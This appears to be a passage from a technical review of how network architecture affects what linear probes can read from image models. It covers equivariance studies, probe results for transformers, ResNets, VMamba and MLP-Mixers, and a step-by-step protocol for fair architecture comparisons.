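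Comparing the MLP with the convolutional network is fairer, since both have the same images, task, training settings and activation size. But the convolutional network's last encoder layer connects every filter to all 8,192 values of the grid, so it is effectively a fully connected layer, and it holds 99.8% of the encoder's weights. The comparison is therefore between two mostly fully connected networks, one of which starts with two small convolutional layers.

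### What an architecture builds in

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so when a shape moves, the layer produces the same pattern at a new position (*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, 2021). Attention can learn to behave like a convolution but doesn't have to. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing in its design relates one position to another.

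None of these designs has a built-in response to 90-degree rotations. The following are conjectures about why the MLP's activations might change less than the convolutional network's under these rotations.

Convolutional filters often respond to edges at a particular angle. When a drawing is rotated by 90°, its vertical edges become horizontal, so different channels respond and the input to the dense layer changes a lot. For the MLP, which has no such filters, a 90° rotation is one of many possible reorderings of the pixels. Training on all four rotations may have favoured units that sum over large regions and whose outputs change little when the drawing is rotated.

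It is also possible that a few properties unaffected by rotation, such as the total amount of ink, account for most of the variation in the MLP's activations. R² gives the most weight to whatever varies most, so the MLP could look stable under rotation even if everything it represents about individual shapes changes. Scaling every entry to the same variance before computing R² would reduce this effect, although a property spread over many entries could still dominate.

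The convolutional network is also slightly asymmetric under quarter turns. Its first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, so on a 64-pixel grid they are centred on even-numbered rows and columns. A quarter turn would move some of those centres to odd-numbered positions, so the network samples a turned drawing at slightly different places.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how architectures respond to transformations. It tested 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-based networks. The method rotates or shifts the input slightly, reverses that change in the output if the output is still an image-like grid, and measures how fast the result changes. A perfectly equivariant network scores zero.

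One study found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and other networks with the same test accuracy. More accurate networks were more equivariant, regardless of design. Larger models, more training data and better training recipes each reduced equivariance error more than a filter designed to make convolutional networks respond properly to shifts. Both kinds of network were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike their training data.

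Gruver and colleagues attribute much of the error to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. For example, a grid of eight points can represent at most four cycles, so a pattern with six cycles appears as two cycles running the other way. If the image shifts to the right, the pattern on the grid moves left three times as far. Convolutional networks alias when they shrink their grids, and transformers when they cut the image into patches. Nonlinear functions add fine detail that can alias in any of these networks.

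This is good evidence against assuming that convolution makes a trained network more equivariant. It is less directly relevant to the shape networks, because the measure uses tiny movements and most of the analysis is of final outputs. A network's activations could be very stable under a one-degree turn and still be quite different after a 90° turn.

### Transformers and ResNets, layer by layer

Most comparisons of architectures by linear probing use photographs and measure the depth at which the object's category becomes accessible. In the classic one, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) fitted ridge regression probes for ImageNet categories at many depths of transformers and ResNets, with ten training images per category. Most of the networks had been trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million photographs.

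Probes on the middle layers of the larger transformers performed much better than probes at the same relative depth in the ResNets. Raghu and colleagues also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same images. A transformer's early and late layers were much more alike than a ResNet's, and the lower half of a ResNet resembled only about the lowest quarter of a transformer.

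One reason is that attention lets any patch receive information from any other in the first layer, while a small convolutional filter covers only a local area. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, also have more influence in transformers. When the researchers removed them from one block, the representations in the layers before and after it were no longer similar.

Raghu and colleagues tested whether a ResNet's early layers score poorly because they have few channels. They cut each early layer's feature grid into patches and flattened every patch, which gave the probe nearly as many inputs as it gets from the last layer. The scores barely improved, so the small number of channels does not explain the weak early layers.

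The comparison is much less controlled in other respects. The transformer ViT-L/16 has 307 million parameters, about 12 times as many as an ordinary ResNet-50. Training data also differed. In the middle layers of the large transformers, probes were about 30 points more accurate when the networks had been trained on JFT-300M than when they had been trained on ImageNet alone. The early attention layers learned to focus on nearby patches with more data, but not with ImageNet alone. A statement such as "transformers have better middle layers" is therefore incomplete without the training data.

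How a network makes its final prediction also affects probe results. Raghu and colleagues fitted probes to single positions in the last layers. One position was enough to identify the object fairly well in a ResNet, but not in a standard transformer, because only the transformer's class token has to summarise the image. When they trained a transformer to average its patches instead, as a ResNet does, probes on single patches did about as well as probes on the average. A researcher who had compared only the ResNet and the standard transformer might have attributed the difference to convolution, when it comes from the pooling.

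### ResNet-152 and a vision transformer

In a 2022 thesis that appeared online in 2025, Doimo compared a 152-layer ResNet with a 24-block transformer, both trained to classify ImageNet. The probes classified images either into 300 categories or as animals or objects, using 75,000 images for training and 15,000 for validation.

| Probing task | Accuracy levels off in ResNet-152 | Accuracy levels off in the transformer |
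|---|---|---|
| Animal or object | around layer 124 of 152 | around block 11 of 24 |
| 300 categories | after layer 151 | around block 18 of 24 |

In both networks, the broad distinction became accessible at an earlier layer than the fine one, and probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. The transformer reached its best scores earlier, at 46% and 75% of its depth, compared with 82% and 99% for the ResNet.

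This agrees with what Raghu and colleagues found, but the networks and their probes differ in more than architecture. The transformer correctly classified 85% of ImageNet's test images, and a ResNet-152 that Doimo trained correctly classified 78.8%. The ResNet probe used the average of each channel and a learning rate of 0.1, while the transformer probe used the class token and a learning rate of 0.01. The transformer's token has 1,024 entries in every block, but the number of channels in the ResNet doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 after layer 142. This happens just before the last gains in the ResNet's 300-category score, so some of those gains may come from a larger probe.

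The probe's accuracy rose steadily through the ResNet's layers, but Doimo's clustering analysis, which uses no labels, found that category groups formed abruptly near the output. A probe is trained with labels, so it can find a boundary through a cloud of images that has no gaps. Whether a ResNet's representations seem to develop gradually or suddenly therefore depends on the method used to measure them.

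*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) measures how unevenly accuracy changes across a network. It fits ImageNet probes at every layer and calculates the standard deviation of the changes in accuracy from one layer to the next. If probes at four layers reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, every step is 20 points and the standard deviation is zero. If they reach 20%, 25%, 75% and 80%, the steps are 5, 50 and 5 points and the standard deviation is about 21. The probes were trained on images from ImageNet's validation set, which were not used to train the supervised networks. This is a sensible precaution because a classifier may separate the classes more cleanly in its training images than in new ones.

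The same paper describes attention-based networks as changing more smoothly with depth than convolutional ones such as ConvNeXt. This refers to which images are neighbours at each layer, and may not hold for probe accuracy.

The training task can affect how probe accuracy changes across layers more than architecture does. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) fitted probes to an early, a middle and a deep layer of several convolutional networks and transformers, to sort images of textures into their original categories. Accuracy peaked in the deep layer of every network except iGPT, a transformer that generates images. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layer, probably because its last layers have to prepare the pixel output.

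### Objects that share a scene

Attention can carry information about one object in a photograph to the patches of another, while convolution spreads it only a short distance per layer. Khajuria and colleagues tested for a difference with their balanced photographs, which pair a main object, such as a cat or dog, with a secondary object, such as a chair or bed, usually from a set of four. They fitted a linear probe for each object at a single randomly chosen position in the last layer.

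| Input to the probe | Object to identify | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | main | 84% | 72% |
| Random position | secondary | 54% | 45% |
| Positions on the secondary object | main | 88% | 80% |
| Positions on the main object | secondary | 60% | 59% |

Khajuria and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network keeps information about objects more localised. The first three rows support this, but the last row shows almost no difference.

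It is unclear how closely the two networks are matched. The convolutional network is a ResNet from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, and the researchers present the result as a comparison with CLIP's transformer. But they also report a score of 84% for a random position in a transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. If the numbers in the table come from that transformer, the two networks differ in training task as well as architecture.

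Training made a large difference among the transformers. Probes on the class token of the larger CLIP transformer identified both objects in 66% of photographs, compared with 49% for the transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. This 17-point gap is larger than any in the table, but the two transformers also differ in size.

### A closely matched pair

Among recent studies, Yu and Park's comes closest to matching the networks it compares. It uses the "Tiny" versions of VMamba and MambaOut, neither of which is a transformer or an MLP. Both were trained on ImageNet and shrink the image in four stages, and their accuracies are 81.3% and 81.5%, respectively. VMamba uses selective scan to pass information along rows and columns in four directions, while MambaOut uses 7 by 7 convolutions.

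VMamba and MambaOut have nearly equal accuracy, but their representations, compared with CKA, are much alike in the early stages and quite different in the last. To locate the class information, Yu and Park scaled every token in the last layer to length one, which keeps only its direction, and gave single tokens to each network's own classifier. On average, a token was classified correctly 52.5% of the time in VMamba and 31.5% in MambaOut, which depends more on the length of its tokens.

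The difference also appeared when Yu and Park trained the networks further to label every region of a scene. VMamba scored 47.9 and MambaOut 47.1, but when the final labelling stage received only tokens scaled to length one, VMamba dropped to 47.5 and MambaOut to 41.5. A probe that normalises each token before pooling could therefore change which of the two networks looks better.

Yu and Park also tested whether selective scan, which seemed the likely cause, explains why VMamba's longest tokens tend to lie on the background. They removed the mechanism, retrained the network and found the same pattern, so they conclude that selective scan alone is not responsible. Changing one component and retraining gives much stronger evidence than comparing two trained networks that differ in many ways, but architecture comparisons usually lack such a test.

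### The thin evidence on MLP-Mixers

The MLP in the shape experiments sees the whole drawing as one long list of pixels. Modern MLP networks for photographs look more like transformers. *Can Attention Enable MLPs To Catch Up With CNNs?* (2021) explains the best-known design, MLP-Mixer. It cuts the image into S patches and represents each as C numbers, which gives a table X with S rows and C columns. Each block then does two things:

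U = X + f₂(σ(f₁(norm(X)ᵀ)))ᵀ

Y = U + f₄(σ(f₃(norm(U))))

The functions f₁ to f₄ are linear layers, σ is a nonlinear function and norm rescales the entries. Transposing the table (ᵀ) lets the first step mix information between patches, one channel at a time. The second step mixes the channels within each patch. A Mixer thus moves information across the whole image in its first block, as a transformer can, but its weights don't depend on the image.

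Linear probes of such networks are hard to find, and there seem to be none on shape images. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) includes one Mixer and one transformer, both trained on ImageNet, but it models the density of each class in activation space rather than fitting a classifier. The early layers of both networks showed no unusual structure, while some other layers had less variation between classes. The researchers considered the full set of experiments too demanding to repeat for these two designs.

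The networks needed for a better study already exist. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) lists several sizes of Mixer and of ResMLP, a related design. Some come in two versions, one trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories and the other on ImageNet-21k. Probing both versions of one network would separate the effect of the data from that of the design. Gruver and colleagues made a similar comparison for equivariance and found that a large ResMLP became more equivariant with more training data.

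Until such probes exist, results from the small shape MLP say little about Mixers, because the two share hardly more than a name.

### A fair comparison

A researcher who wants to know whether architecture affects what a probe can read from drawings of shapes could proceed as follows.

1. **Train every network on the same images and the same task.** For the shape battery, that means an MLP, a convolutional network and a small transformer that all rebuild the drawings. The convolutional network should use filters smaller than the grid throughout, and end with pooling or a small dense layer. To study rotation, train one set of networks with random quarter turns and another without, since turning the training images may matter more than the design.

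2. **Match accuracy and size separately.** It is usually impossible to match both at once, because one design may need more parameters to reach the same accuracy. Train each architecture at four or five sizes and plot its probe score against its reconstruction error on new drawings, then against its number of parameters. If one curve lies above the others on both plots, the advantage is unlikely to come from size or general quality. Odonnat and colleagues matched size alone, by comparing four families of transformers at 307 million parameters each, but the families still differed in how they had learned.

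3. **Give each network its best readout.** The same readout can suit one design and handicap another. In the sweep by Odonnat and colleagues, the standard 307-million-parameter transformer averaged 64.3% over 18 datasets when the probe read the widened tokens of the last feedforward network just before the nonlinear function, and 68.2% just after it. The widened tokens are not always the best choice. In a smaller study, Odonnat and colleagues found that the normalised input to the feedforward network worked better for images close to the training data. Every network should get the same sweep of readouts.

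4. **Equalise the width of the probe's input.** If the networks are new, the simplest solution is to build a 256-entry layer into each. For existing networks, principal component analysis can reduce every activation to 256 entries, with the components calculated from the training images alone. This may drop a faint but useful signal, which reporting the score at full width as well will reveal.

5. **Train several copies from different random starts.** The copies, not the test images, are the sample from which to judge an architecture. If the scores of copies have a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula for comparing SAEs gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.045 with three copies of each network and 0.029 with five. Even then, the result applies to the particular designs tested. A claim about MLPs in general needs several depths and widths.

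6. **Probe an untrained copy of each network.** Architectures differ before they learn anything, as the untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 did on the images of letters built from smaller letters. Suppose that a convolutional network scores 0.90 after training and 0.80 before, and an MLP scores 0.85 and 0.50. The convolutional network has the more useful activations, but training improved the MLP's far more. Which of these matters depends on the claim.

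Comparing a network with an untrained copy also shows how much training reduces a probe's error. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer for the distance of each part of a scene from the camera. The average error was 0.875 metres at the best layer and about 1.07 metres for an untrained copy, so training removed only about 18% of the error. An MLP probe on the trained network's last layer had an error of 1.26 metres, worse than a linear probe on the untrained copy, probably because the MLP probe overfitted.

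7. **Test rotation with a probe as well as with R².** Fit a probe for "is there a C?" to unturned drawings, then apply it to turned ones without refitting. If its score holds up in the MLP and collapses in the convolutional network, the MLP represents the shape in a way that survives rotation. If it collapses in both, the MLP's higher no-change score probably came from something else, such as the amount of ink.
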